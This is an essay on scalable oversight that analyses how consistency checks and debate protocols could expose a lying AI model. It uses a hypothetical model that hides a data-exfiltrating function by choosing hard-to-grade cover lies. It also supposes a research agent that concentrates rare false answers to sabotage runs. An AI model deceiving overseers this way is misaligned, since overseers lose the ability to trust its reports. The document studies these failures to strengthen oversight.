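# How consistency checks force one lie to become many

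## Why a rare lie can survive training

Consistency checking is a proposed way to catch an AI model in a lie when nobody can look up the right answer. The overseer (whoever supervises the model) asks one question and then others that are logically related to it. Suppose the overseer knows that a failed valve makes a chemical plant unsafe to restart. If the model says that a restart is safe but also that a valve has failed, the overseer can see the contradiction without inspecting the valve. To avoid the contradiction, the model has to lie about the valve too, and then perhaps about the maintenance log, so one lie becomes many. The hope is that training, which mostly misses a single lie, can already deal with many.

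### A judge who knows less than the model

Developers train language models partly by reward. The model gives an answer, a person or another model scores it, and training makes highly scored answers more likely. This works while the judge can tell good answers from bad ones, but it becomes less reliable once the model knows more than the judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out an entire social science research project. The agent might compute statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then write its paper about whichever result looked most surprising. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished product directly. Researchers call the problem of accurately scoring such work *scalable oversight*.

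One of the main proposals is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei put forward in 2018. Two AI debaters argue about whether an answer is right, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The debaters keep narrowing the dispute until it reaches a point the judge can settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a piece of software. One debater writes the code, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The coder traces through the function to defend it, and the critic objects that a library call inside it behaves differently from what the trace assumes. The judge then only has to check which version of the library is running, without having to understand the rest of the code.

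A known weakness of debate is that a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that both sides know a flaw exists but neither can find it. For example, a quick test can show that a large product of two secret primes isn't prime, but a debater can still insist that it is, divide the possible factors into intervals, claim that no interval contains a factor, and challenge the opponent to name the interval that does. To answer, the opponent would have to factor the number, which is infeasible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol in which the opponent assigns probabilities to the subclaims instead of looking for the flaw, which lets the researchers prove a guarantee about what the model will answer.

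### What the guarantee covers

The theorem guarantees accuracy on average, not on every question. It assumes that the model can answer the subclaims correctly when it tries, and that the arguments don't depend on small changes in the probabilities. It applies to every near-optimal equilibrium of the debate game, in which one debater commits to a strategy, the other responds to it, and each comes within a small margin of its best payoff. At any such equilibrium, the model correctly answers a question drawn at random from the training distribution with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is small. It therefore answers falsely on at most a share ε of questions, weighted by how often they come up.

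The last few false answers can survive training because they barely lower the average score. If a true answer scores 1 and a false one scores 0, a model that answers a share *w* of questions falsely averages 1 − *w*. If training stops within ε of a perfect score, *w* could be anything up to ε. A false answer to a question that comes up once in a million lowers the average by only one millionth.

Suppose ε is 0.1% and the model will face a million equally likely questions, so up to 1,000 of its answers can be false. If the false answers fell at random, an important question, such as whether a new system is safe to switch on, would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting one. Across ten such questions, the chance of at least one false answer would still be only about 1%. But the bound doesn't require false answers to fall at random, so a model that chooses which questions to answer falsely can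 do so on all ten and stay 990 false answers under the limit. The bound is an *average-case* guarantee, which limits the share of failures, whereas a *worst-case* guarantee covers every question. An average-case guarantee does protect questions that people ask constantly, since a false answer to one of those would use up ε by itself, but it leaves rare questions at risk.

Spot checks would probably miss a rare lie. Suppose an overseer could establish the truth for 10,000 of the million questions, picked at random. The overseer would catch about ten lies if the model had told 1,000, but would have a 99% chance of missing a single lie.

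### False answers, mistakes and lies

The ε in these theorems counts false answers, whether they are lies or mistakes. A *lie* is an answer that differs from what the model believes, and a *mistake* is a false answer that the model gives sincerely. A lie can be true if the model denies something it wrongly believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, separates honesty from accuracy in this way. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have used its scenarios to elicit lies. They ask a model something in a neutral setting, apply pressure, for instance by casting it as a family's representative, and look for an answer that contradicts the earlier one.

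Debate theory mostly doesn't distinguish lies from sincere mistakes. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, define honesty as "outputting correct answers". *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes finding a formal notion of honesty that is weaker than correctness. The distinction affects how many lies ε permits. If 900 of the 1,000 permitted false answers are sincere mistakes, 100 can be lies. A more knowledgeable model makes fewer mistakes, so it can tell more lies under the same ε.

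### Where the gap sits in a safety case

UK AISI pointed out in its May 2025 alignment agenda that learning theory usually guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε and treats the remaining failures as random draws from the data. In the worst case for safety, it wrote, a model "could strategically control the failures". Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, an earlier essay on AI control, makes a similar point about supervised learning, where errors may come "at the worst possible time" because it is hard to say much about when they happen.

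Buhl and colleagues show how much weight this gap has to bear. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, and theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example with faked results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases.
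3. During deployment the error rate does not drift past ε, a slightly larger share, because training continues.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at an error rate of ε.

None of these is secure yet. Buhl and colleagues write that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques". Irving, one of the co-authors, has since left the Institute to found a nonprofit, Resolution. Its founders warn in their June 2026 launch post that debate is useless if practical training can't reach the safe equilibria. In an interview recorded the same month, Irving told 80,000 Hours that "None of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale."

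Even if the error rate stays below ε, whether that is enough depends on the stakes. Buhl and colleagues use Christiano's definition, in which a setting is *low-stakes* if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. If ρ is the most that any single decision can change the outcome, and *k* is the number of steps before the next round of retraining, the stakes are low when ρ*k* is small compared with the total value at stake. In their scenario, the agent works for perhaps twelve hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. Because the remaining errors can't be identified, Buhl and colleagues assume that each one is as harmful as it could be, and argue that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can fit into a run.

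Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, sabotage takes 20 bad ones, and ε is again 0.1%. A run then contains one bad action on average, and the chance of 20 occurring at random is negligible. But over 1,000 runs the bound permits 1,000 bad actions, and an agent that concentrated them could sabotage 50 runs. Buhl and colleagues rely on the resets and on continued retraining to limit coordinated actions, but they concede that actions in separate runs might still be coordinated because the same underlying system produces them all.

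In a *high-stakes* setting, a single error can be disastrous, so the argument fails. An error rate of ε is by definition no longer tolerable. The claim that the error rate stays stable also fails, because retraining after an error comes too late. Buhl and colleagues expect that the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

One response is to change the game, as Li and colleagues did in October 2026 with a protocol that makes honesty the best policy on each individual question. In their example, a debater named Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that two thirds of published papers support it, although a majority would be enough. If the assumption lacks majority support, at least one sixth of Alice's statements about individual papers must be false. Her opponent Bob picks at random from the papers she counted as supportive, so his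 chance of finding a false statement is at least 1/6 ÷ 2/3, or one in four. If Alice claims only a bare majority, 50 papers out of 99, a single false statement could change the result, and the rules let Bob reject her argument as too fragile. This worst-case guarantee applies to the game and doesn't establish how close training will bring a model to the best play. A model that plays badly on one question in a million still loses only about a millionth of its average reward.

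### From entangled truths to a testable argument

Consistency checking is meant to make a lone lie impossible, and it leaves the bound on the average unchanged. The intuition goes back at least to Sir Walter Scott's line about the tangled web of deceit, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, quotes in his 2008 essay *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*. Yudkowsky imagines telling a geologist that a pebble came from a beach at Half Moon Bay. The geologist may know at once that this is false, because the rock is the wrong kind or shows too little wear, and a liar who knows nothing about pebbles can't guess which detail will expose the lie. In another example, somebody claims to have been on a business trip, then has to invent confidential negotiations to explain it, and then an absent boss when the listener proposes to call and say thanks.

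Yudkowsky concedes that "not all lies are uncovered, not all liars are punished." Some links between facts are also too faint to use. A penny on Earth pulls on the Moon, but nobody could learn from the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails. One reader commented that many lies succeed because people rarely bother to check. Another brought up an AI that lies about its own goals, and saw no way to expose the lie before the AI acted on those goals.

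That last case is close to the one that matters here, and it shows two gaps in the intuition. Yudkowsky's liars contradict evidence in the world, whereas the overseer of a very capable model may have little to check an answer against except the model's other answers. People also get caught largely because they fail to foresee the facts connected to their lie, and a capable model might foresee them all. So the argument from consistency has to show that even a liar who never slips up needs more lies than ε allows. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, another list of open problems, includes a similar hypothesis, that each added rule of logical consistency shrinks the space of false arguments faster than the space of true ones. The Institute asked researchers to formalise and test it.

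Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Training holds the average error rate at or below ε, over a range of questions that includes the ones used for checking. *Needs testing*, since it inherits the doubts about the first three claims of the safety case.
2. The model gives the same answer to a question whenever and however the overseer asks it. *Needs testing.*
3. The overseer knows and checks enough *relations*, logical rules that link the answers to two or more questions, to connect any question worth lying about to many others. *Needs testing.*
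4. An *isolated lie*, one that the model tells while answering every related question truthfully, breaks at least one of those relations. *Needs testing*: it is plainly so for a question and its negation, and less plainly for looser relations.
5. The overseer can tell such a *violation* from the contradictions that honest models produce anyway. *Needs testing.*
6. To keep a lie hidden, the model must therefore add *cover lies*, further lies that repair the violations, until its answers break no relation. This follows from premises 2 to 5.
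7. Any set of false answers that contains the lie and breaks no relation makes up more than a share ε of the questions asked. *Needs testing.*
8. Conclusion: a model that meets the bound in premise 1 cannot lie about such a question without exposing itself.

Premises 1 and 7 trade off against each other. With a million equally likely questions and ε at 0.1%, every lie would have to force more than 1,000 false answers, counting itself. If training could bring ε down to one in 100,000, more than ten would be enough. The argument is appealing largely because no premise requires the overseer to know any true answer in advance. But this is also the reason to distrust premise 1, because a judge with no independent access to the truth may reward a false story that is consistent. A 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, already described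 this difficulty.

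## How logical relations turn one false answer into several

The kind of relation that the overseer checks determines how many cover lies a lie needs and whether the model can choose them. A negation or a rewording always requires another false answer to stay consistent. An implication requires one in only one direction, and splitting a claim into a hundred parts may require no more false answers than splitting it into two.

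*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the general form these relations share. If questions are related in a certain way, their true answers must be related in a matching way, and a person can verify both relations. For example, a football team must survive the group stage to win the World Cup, so it is inconsistent to predict that Argentina will win the tournament but go out in the group stage. If the answers violate the matching relation, at least one of them must be false, but the violation doesn't show which.

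### A function that sends data

Suppose a company asks an AI model to review a software package before installing it. One function in the package reads a user's contacts into a buffer (a temporary store in memory), encrypts them and sends them to a server outside the company. No other function sends user data anywhere. The overseer asks whether this function sends user data to an outside server. The model knows that it does but says no. The table lists that lie and eight related questions.

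| Question | True answer | Answer after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Does the function send user data to an outside server? | Yes | No (the lie) |
| Is it true that the function sends no user data to any outside server? | No | Has to be yes |
| Does running the function transmit user data to a server outside the company? | Yes | Has to be no |
| Does it encrypt user data and send it to an outside server? | Yes | Has to be no |
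| Does it open a network connection? | Yes | Can stay yes |
| Does any function in the package send user data to an outside server? | Yes | Has to change, unless the next answer does |
| Does any other function in the package do so? | No | Has to change, unless the previous answer does |
| Does the function read user data into the buffer? | Yes | Has to change, unless the next answer does |
| Does it pass the buffer's contents to a network call to an outside server? | Yes | Has to change, unless the previous answer does |

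The question whether the function sends *no* user data is the *negation* of the original question, so exactly one of the two has the answer yes. Having falsely said no to the original, the model must lie again by saying yes to its negation. The question about transmitting data is *equivalent* to the original, meaning that the two have the same answer in every possible situation, so the model must repeat the lie there. Both cover lies are forced, but the model can easily work them out from the wording alone.

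Each time an overseer rewords a question, a model that lied the first time must lie again to stay consistent, provided that the two versions mean the same thing. That equivalence is hard to guarantee. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 write three paraphrases of each of 104 forecasting questions and removed the bad ones by hand, but they still warned that some of the remaining paraphrases might describe different events. In the software example, a model might argue that encrypted contacts no longer count as user data. Some equivalences don't depend on wording. If a chess position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning, so even a weak player can use rotations to test a very strong engine.

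### Which way a lie spreads

One claim *implies* another if the first can't be true without the second. For example, if the function sends data to a server, it must open a network connection. This rules out only one combination of answers, which is saying that the function sends data but doesn't open a connection. A model that denies sending data can therefore still tell the truth about the connection, and say that the function uses it to download updates.

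The denial spreads in the other direction, to claims that imply the denied one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the example of someone who believes that George is a criminal and also that he is a mass murderer. If they stop believing that he is a criminal, they must also stop believing that he is a mass murderer. But they could learn that he isn't a mass murderer and still believe that he is a criminal. Someone who merely stops believing that George is a criminal can leave open whether he committed the murders, but a model that denies he is a criminal and has to answer yes or no must deny the murders too.

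A lie that asserts something false commits the liar to everything it implies. Suppose the model protects the guilty function by accusing another one, which only formats dates. It now has to say that the date function opens a network connection and has access to user data, neither of which is true. It doesn't have to accept more specific charges, such as that the function sends the data at midnight. The same rule applies to denials, since denying a charge implies denying every more specific version of it.

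This makes denials awkward to check. The natural follow-up is to look for signs of the thing denied, such as an open connection, but a liar can admit to any one of those signs without contradicting the denial. The overseer has to ask about claims that would imply the denied one, and these are often details that only the model knows, such as which server receives the data. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a list of open problems, raises a similar problem. Some questions have obvious variants, such as the contrapositive ("if the function opens no connection, does it send no data?"), but in general the model itself has to discover which other questions bear on an answer. Nobody knows whether checking any fixed number of questions is enough to make all of a model's answers consistent.

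### Building questions with "and" and "or"

An overseer who doesn't know the details can still make a claim more specific by *conjunction*, which joins it to another claim with "and". The model has denied that the function sends user data, so it must also deny that the function encrypts the data and sends it. The added claim doesn't have to be relevant. If the package uses Python, the true answer to "Does the function send user data, and does the package use Python?" is yes, but the model has to say no.

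*Disjunction* joins claims with "or" and is true if at least one of them is. Asking whether any function in the package sends user data means asking whether this function does, or the next one, and so on. If the model truthfully says that some function does and that none of the others do, the overseer can conclude that it must be this one. To avoid this, the model has to answer one of those questions falsely, but it can choose which. It would probably deny that any function sends data, because falsely saying that another function does has consequences of its own.

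Medieval logicians had a formal exercise in which one person agreed to defend a statement, which could be false, while an opponent put further statements to him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes*. Under the logician Walter Burley's rules, the respondent had to concede whatever followed from the original statement and his earlier answers, deny whatever conflicted with them, and otherwise answer according to what he knew. The rules never forced him to contradict himself, as long as the original statement could have been true. Logical relations between answers can therefore make such a lie harder to maintain, but they can't force a contradiction from a liar who keeps track of every answer.

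The opponent could do this with any unrelated false statement, such as that an outside firm has audited the package. He would ask whether the function sends user data *or* a firm has audited the package. The true answer is yes, because the function does send data. But a respondent who has already denied that it sends data and now says yes must concede that a firm has audited the package. A liar who isn't bound by Burley's rules could falsely say no to the combined question instead, but that also adds one lie.

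Any unrelated statement can therefore force the liar to give another false answer. A true statement does this when the overseer joins it to the original with "and", and a false one does it when joined with "or". The overseer doesn't need to know whether the statement is true, and can ask about it alone and in both combinations. A thousand unrelated statements would require at least a thousand cover lies. But the model could work out these lies mechanically, and they would reveal nothing more about the function. Whether asking such odd questions helps depends on how much weight they carry in training.

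### Splitting a claim into parts

The last two questions in the table split the original claim into parts. If the function reads user data into the buffer and passes the buffer's contents to a network call to an outside server, then it sends user data to an outside server. This kind of *decomposition* is the basis of debate. It also usually requires the fewest additional lies, because the model can deny the whole claim by denying only one part and telling the truth about the other.

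This last false answer completes the model's *cover set*, a smallest set of false answers that contains the lie and breaks no relation. It has six members: the lie, the three answers that the model had no choice about, one of the two answers about the package's functions, and one of the two parts. The model can answer the other three questions truthfully. Since it has two choices, each with two options, there are four cover sets of this size. The size depends on what the overseer asks. Without the question about the other functions, five false answers would be enough.

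The model has to plan ahead to use this freedom. Roger Swyneshed, a fourteenth-century logician, proposed simpler rules for the medieval exercise. The respondent compared each new statement only with the one he was defending and ignored his other answers. Suppose a respondent sitting in Oxford has agreed to defend the statement that he is in Rome or running. He concedes that he isn't in Rome, which is true and doesn't contradict the defended statement by itself. He then concedes that he isn't running, for the same reason. The three statements can't all be true. A model that denied sending data, but told the truth whenever an answer seemed harmless on its own, would make the same mistake by admitting both parts.

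Under Burley's rules, the order of the questions can determine which answer is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the respondent defends the claim that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania. The opponent asks whether Atlanta is south of the Mason–Dixon line, which runs along Pennsylvania's southern border. The respondent truthfully says yes, and then has to agree that the capital of Pennsylvania is south of the line, which is false. If the opponent asks about the capital first, the respondent truthfully says no, and then has to deny that Atlanta is south of the line. An overseer could use this by asking first about whatever is hardest to check. If the liar answered that question truthfully, they would then have to lie about something easier to check. This would work only if the liar didn't anticipate the later question.

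Logic doesn't determine which of several facts to deny. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, imagines a database of four facts: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white. If the bird turns out to be black, at least one of the four has to go, and Gärdenfors discusses the idea of giving up the least important. A liar who wants to pass off a white bird as black faces the same choice, but would look for the fact that is hardest to check. An overseer who hasn't seen the bird can look up Sweden on a map, but can't easily find out where the bird came from. The liar could also say that all European swans are white except this one, and leave nearly everything else unchanged.

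In the software example, one line of code may be enough to show that the function reads the contacts, but the overseer might have to trace the buffer through several libraries to show that it reaches the network call. A lying model would therefore deny the second part. It could also truthfully admit both parts and falsely say that something empties the buffer in between, since the two parts imply the whole only if nothing does. Buhl and colleagues distinguish subclaims that logically imply a claim from subclaims that need a side-claim to explain why they are enough, and a side-claim is one more thing the model can lie about.

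The overseer can keep splitting whichever part the model denies, but each split may add only one false answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a natural way to split a computation. All its steps are correct if both halves are correct, and each half splits in the same way until only single steps remain. Suppose a computation of about a million steps contains one wrong step, and a model claims that they are all correct. After 20 rounds of splitting there are about two million claims, of which only 21 are false, one at each level including the top. If the computation were a thousand times longer, the model would need only ten more false claims.

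Breaking a claim into parts forces a liar to tell more lies when the claim doesn't need every part to be true. Alice claimed that two thirds of published papers supported her assumption. If most didn't support it, she would have had to misreport at least a sixth of all the papers. When a claim does depend on every part, the liar may have to misreport only one.

Unlike the other relations, decomposition can also produce claims that are easier to check. A reworded question is as hard to check as the original, but a single line of code or step of a computation may be easy. Somebody can trace the lie down to a claim that the overseer can check directly, but only if they can tell which part is false at each level.

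### When nobody can find the false step

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics. To qualify, judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The dishonest debater could often produce an *obfuscated argument*, whose flaw neither side could find. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, it was possible to construct one for every physics question they were studying.

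A debater can support a wrong answer with a subclaim that would help to prove it but has only about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends the subclaim in the same way, and so on. Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic that shows why this works. To argue for a false claim F, the debater picks a claim A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. So exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. Splitting each assertion again with another uncertain claim gives four assertions, exactly one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and an opponent who challenges one at random has about a 0.1% chance of hitting the false one.

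By that stage the debater can believe each of the 1,024 assertions, since each is 99.9% likely to be true. One of them must still be false, but asserting it isn't a lie. A method that compared what a model says with what it believes might find nothing wrong at that level, even though the model knows that F is false. This couldn't happen in the software example as described, because the model knows where the data goes and has to lie about some part of the route. Obfuscation becomes possible when a model knows that a conclusion is false but doesn't know which step of the argument fails, as with the product of two secret primes.

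A judge can't reject every argument that is long enough to hide a flaw, because honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, and each had around 30 subclaims before it was half finished. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a subclaim to side with the honest debater. Nearly every step the judge checks in an obfuscated argument will be correct, just as every step in an honest one will be. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

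This is evidence about human debaters. Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In 2025, UK AISI still listed it as an open question whether obfuscated arguments arise in debates between AI models.

In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the opponent assigns probabilities, which removes most of the reward for such arguments. If one of *q* subclaims is false and nobody knows which, the opponent gives each a 1/*q* chance of being false. The dishonest debater gains only by picking a subclaim whose probability is badly wrong. That debater can't find the false subclaim either, so they will probably pick a true one, where the opponent's probability is off by only 1/*q*.

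This protocol lacks *cross-examination*, a consistency check that an earlier form of debate included. In cross-examination, a debater can question a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate, which has no access to the later argument. The opponent has to settle every detail in advance or risk a contradiction. Buhl and colleagues note that cross-examination penalises a debater for inconsistent claims at the same level of an argument, and that the newer protocol does not. UK AISI has asked researchers for a protocol that restores cross-examination and still prevents obfuscated arguments.

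## When the added lies exceed the error that training tolerates

The lie about the software package needed six false answers, which is well within the limit if training tolerates 1,000 in a million. Training rules out a lie only when its cover set is larger than the whole limit.

### Dividing up the allowance

Let *N* be the number of questions, and suppose that every lie needs a cover set of at least *k* false answers, counting the lie itself. (In the safety case, *k* stood for something else, the number of steps between retrainings.) The model can give at most ε*N* false answers. Assume for now that its answers break no relation and that no false answer belongs to the cover sets of two different lies. Telling *m* lies then takes at least *mk* false answers, so *mk* can't exceed ε*N*, and

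*m* ≤ ε*N*/*k*.

If training tolerates an error rate ε of 0.1% on a million questions, the model can give 1,000 false answers. That allows 166 lies if each requires six false answers, 100 if each requires ten, and one if each requires 1,000. Every lie is ruled out only if *k*, the number of false answers each lie requires, exceeds ε*N*, which is 1,000 here.

This threshold grows with the number of questions. If the model faced a billion questions, training would tolerate a million false answers, and a lie that needed 1,001 of them would again fall within the limit. The share of all questions that a cover set takes up has to exceed ε.

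A smaller *k* can still be useful when a single lie does little harm. The research agent described earlier could take 1,000 bad actions, enough to sabotage 50 runs at 20 per run. If it needed nine false answers to cover each bad action, it could take only 100 bad actions, enough for five runs. If *k* were 51, it could take only 19, too few to sabotage even one run, provided that the cover lies did no damage themselves. So a low-stakes setting might need a *k* of about 50, while a high-stakes setting with the same ε would need more than 1,000.

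### When lies share a cover story

One cover lie can often support several other lies. Suppose many functions in the software package send out user data. The model could explain away each one separately, or it could claim that a firewall blocks everything the package sends. The false answers about the firewall would then support the lies about every function. Some cover lies can't be shared this way. For example, a false answer to the negation of a question about one function doesn't support a lie about another function.

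The table shows how much this could matter, again assuming that training tolerates 1,000 false answers. In the last column, the lies share all their cover lies, so each additional lie adds only one false answer.

| False answers needed for one lie (*k*) | Lies the model can tell if cover sets are separate | Lies it can tell if all cover lies are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 991 |
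| 100 | 10 | 901 |
| 500 | 2 | 501 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,001 | 0 | 0 |

Between these extremes, suppose no false answer serves more than *r* lies. Adding up the sizes of all the cover sets counts each false answer at most *r* times, so *mk* is at most *r*ε*N*, and the number of lies *m* is at most *r*ε*N*/*k*. An overseer would need to know *r* to use this bound, and *r* may be hard to find. UK AISI lists a similar open problem. When an AI system offers many pieces of evidence for a claim, it is difficult to tell whether they are independent or come from one source.

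Overlap stops mattering once *k* exceeds ε*N*, because even the first lie then brings more error than training tolerates. No overseer could protect all million questions without overlap, since only 999 separate sets of 1,001 answers fit into a million, leaving one question out.

### Questions that training rarely asks

In practice, some questions are more likely than others, so a cover set's *weight*, the chance that a question drawn in training belongs to it, matters more than the number of false answers it contains. If every cover set has weight at least *w* and the sets don't overlap, the model can tell at most ε/*w* lies, and it can tell none if *w* exceeds ε. When all questions are equally likely, *w* is *k*/*N* and the bound is the same as before.

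A large cover set can make up a very small share of training. If a lie needs 5,000 false answers, but each of those questions comes up once in 100 million, the whole set makes up 0.005% of training. An ε of 0.1% allows 20 such lies. But a single cover lie exceeds this limit if its question makes up 0.2% of training. A model that can choose between cover sets would therefore pick one made up of questions that rarely come up in training.

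The overseer could respond by asking those questions more often, but Li and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can achieve. They consider a conclusion that depends on the answers to several subclaims, and call a set of subclaims a *sensitive block* if changing all of its answers would reverse the conclusion. A liar can therefore support the opposite conclusion by changing every answer in any one block. Suppose each block is given a weight of zero or more, so that the weights of the blocks containing any one subclaim add up to at most 1, and let *R* be the largest possible total weight. If the blocks don't overlap, *R* is the number of blocks. However the overseer divides the questions among the subclaims, at least one block gets no more than 1/*R* of them. This is because a block picked at random, in proportion to the weights that add up to *R*, gets at most 1/*R* of the questions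 on average, so at least one block must get that share or less.

If a true claim depends on all of its 1,001 parts, a liar can deny it by denying any one of them, so *R* is 1,001. However the questions are divided among the parts, at least one part gets less than 0.1% of them, so denying that part would fit within ε even if training asked only about the parts. But if the claim is that most published papers support an assumption, and two thirds of them do, *R* is only 4. With the right division of questions, every way of denying that claim would involve lying on at least a quarter of the questions.

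The weights also depend on the mix of questions. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* raises this problem about the people who judge debates. They might be wrong on only a share ε of the questions that people normally ask, but trained debaters could steer them towards unusual questions that they mostly get wrong. Similarly, a cover set of a model's answers may be too heavy to falsify under one mix of questions but weigh almost nothing under another.

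### Violations and graded errors

A model that lies about the software function can be penalised in two ways. If it answers every related question truthfully, it breaks five relations, and an overseer who asks those questions can penalise the violations without knowing which answer is false. If it falsifies the related answers as well, the violations disappear, but a judge may mark those answers wrong. The model can also combine the two approaches, falsifying related answers where that adds little penalty and accepting a violation where the overseer seldom checks.

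If nobody can grade the answers, training places no limit on the number of lies, however many false answers each lie needs. If a judge can grade only some of them, the limit is looser. Suppose a lie needs ten false answers, counting the lie itself, and a judge can recognise three of them as false. The other seven go unpenalised, so an allowance of 1,000 marked errors leaves room for 333 lies. Even if each lie needed 10,000 false answers, the same allowance would leave room for two lies if the judge could grade only 5% of the answers.

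Training therefore doesn't favor the smallest cover set. The model would score better with 200 false answers that nobody can grade than with five that somebody can grade. In the bound, *k* must be the smallest number of gradable false answers that any consistent version of the lie requires. Debate might raise *k* by making more answers gradable.

An overseer could also penalise every answer that nobody can verify, but that would punish honest answers too. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of truthfulness in AI systems, suggests a compromise, which is to penalise only overconfident answers to questions that evaluators can't settle. It also points out that these questions often have related questions that are easy to settle. Evaluators may not know how minimum wages affect unemployment, for example, but they can check what economists said in a survey. Still, a related question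 adds nothing to *k* unless its answer is logically connected to the lie. A model could report the survey accurately and lie about unemployment without contradicting itself.

The judge will also get some of the marks wrong, which may keep ε high. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters who learn only from a judge's verdicts and never see the correct answers. For any constant *d* above 1, they constructed problems on which the best fixed strategy makes at most *d* mistakes if the judge is always right. Once the judge errs, every learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times the number of wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answers except where they have been corrupted, and its error rate can fall to the rate of corruption.

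Ignoring constant factors, a judge who gets one verdict in 10,000 wrong could leave the model with an error rate ε of 0.1% when *d* is 10. To exceed that rate over a million questions, a lie would have to force 1,001 gradable false answers, instead of the 101 needed if ε matched the judge's error rate. These are worst cases built for a proof, and practical debate training may do better.

### Asking the whole family at once

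Asking related questions alongside every main question does not reduce the number of topics a model can lie about if training tolerates a fixed fraction ε of false answers. Suppose there are 100,000 topics, each with one main question and nine related ones that are always asked together, and that a lie about a topic makes all ten answers false. If ε is 0.1%, training tolerates 1,000 false answers out of a million, enough for the model to lie about 100 topics. If training asked only the 100,000 main questions, it would tolerate 100 false answers, which is also enough for 100 topics. Adding the related questions multiplies both the false answers per lie and the number of false answers tolerated by ten.

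Related questions improve the bound only if each relates to more than one topic, so that many possible lies would each require a cover lie on the same question. Joining a claim to a thousand unrelated statements with "and" and "or" therefore achieves less than it seems to. It forces a thousand cover lies, but it also adds at least a thousand questions, most of which concern only that claim.

Penalising violations has the same problem. Even if a contradiction forfeits all the points for a topic, the model loses at most one part in 100,000 of its average score by contradicting itself on a topic that comes up once in 100,000 draws. So training alone can't justify assuming that the model's answers violate no consistency relation. To make the loss exceed an ε of 0.1%, the overseer would have to make the penalty more than 100 times the topic's ordinary score, and honest models that contradicted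 themselves by accident would receive it too.

A commenter on UK AISI's post gave an extreme example of a rare family. Someone wants to know whether a computer program ever halts, and can consult a source that is wrong about a small share of all programs. Everything relevant to that program may lie within that share. Training could include questions about an important topic more often, but the weights of separate topics can't add up to more than 1, so if ε is 0.1%, fewer than 1,000 topics can each have a weight above ε.

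### Checking one answer before acting on it

The overseer can instead wait until an answer matters, then question the model about everything related to it before acting. A targeted check like this doesn't depend on how often the topic came up in training. *Truthful AI* describes a version called *truthfulness amplification*, in which a user asks follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change the user's mind about the answer. This works best with systems that answer many follow-up questions, seldom make careless false statements, and "never intentionally tell falsehoods to cover for previous failings".

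If the overseer asks every related question and finds no violation, the model has either told the truth as it sees it or falsified an entire cover set. Multiplying error rates would understate the probability of the second possibility, because a model that has decided to lie will tell every lie in the set. For a model that answers one question in 1,000 falsely, multiplying gives a probability of 1 in 10^30 for ten false answers in a row, which is correct only if its errors are independent.

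To rule out a covered lie, the overseer must be able to grade at least one answer in every possible cover set. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the guarantee that such grading can provide. In its example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two sessions at once, draws requirements at random, and checks each against fixed records. If a conflicting schedule fails one of *J* requirements, each draw exposes it with probability 1/*J*, whatever the model says. The organiser rejects the schedule at the first failure and accepts it after enough passes to keep the chance of accepting a false claim below a level chosen in advance.

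Cover lies make this kind of check much more efficient. If one requirement in 100 fails, the organiser needs 459 random draws to reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 1%, and would do better to check the whole list. If a lie falsifies ten of 100 related answers and the overseer can grade them all, 44 draws are enough. For a given risk, the number of draws depends only on the share of related answers that the lie makes false, not on ε or the total number of questions. The guarantee covers only this one answer. The bound from training limits the total number of lies but doesn't ensure that any particular rare answer is true.

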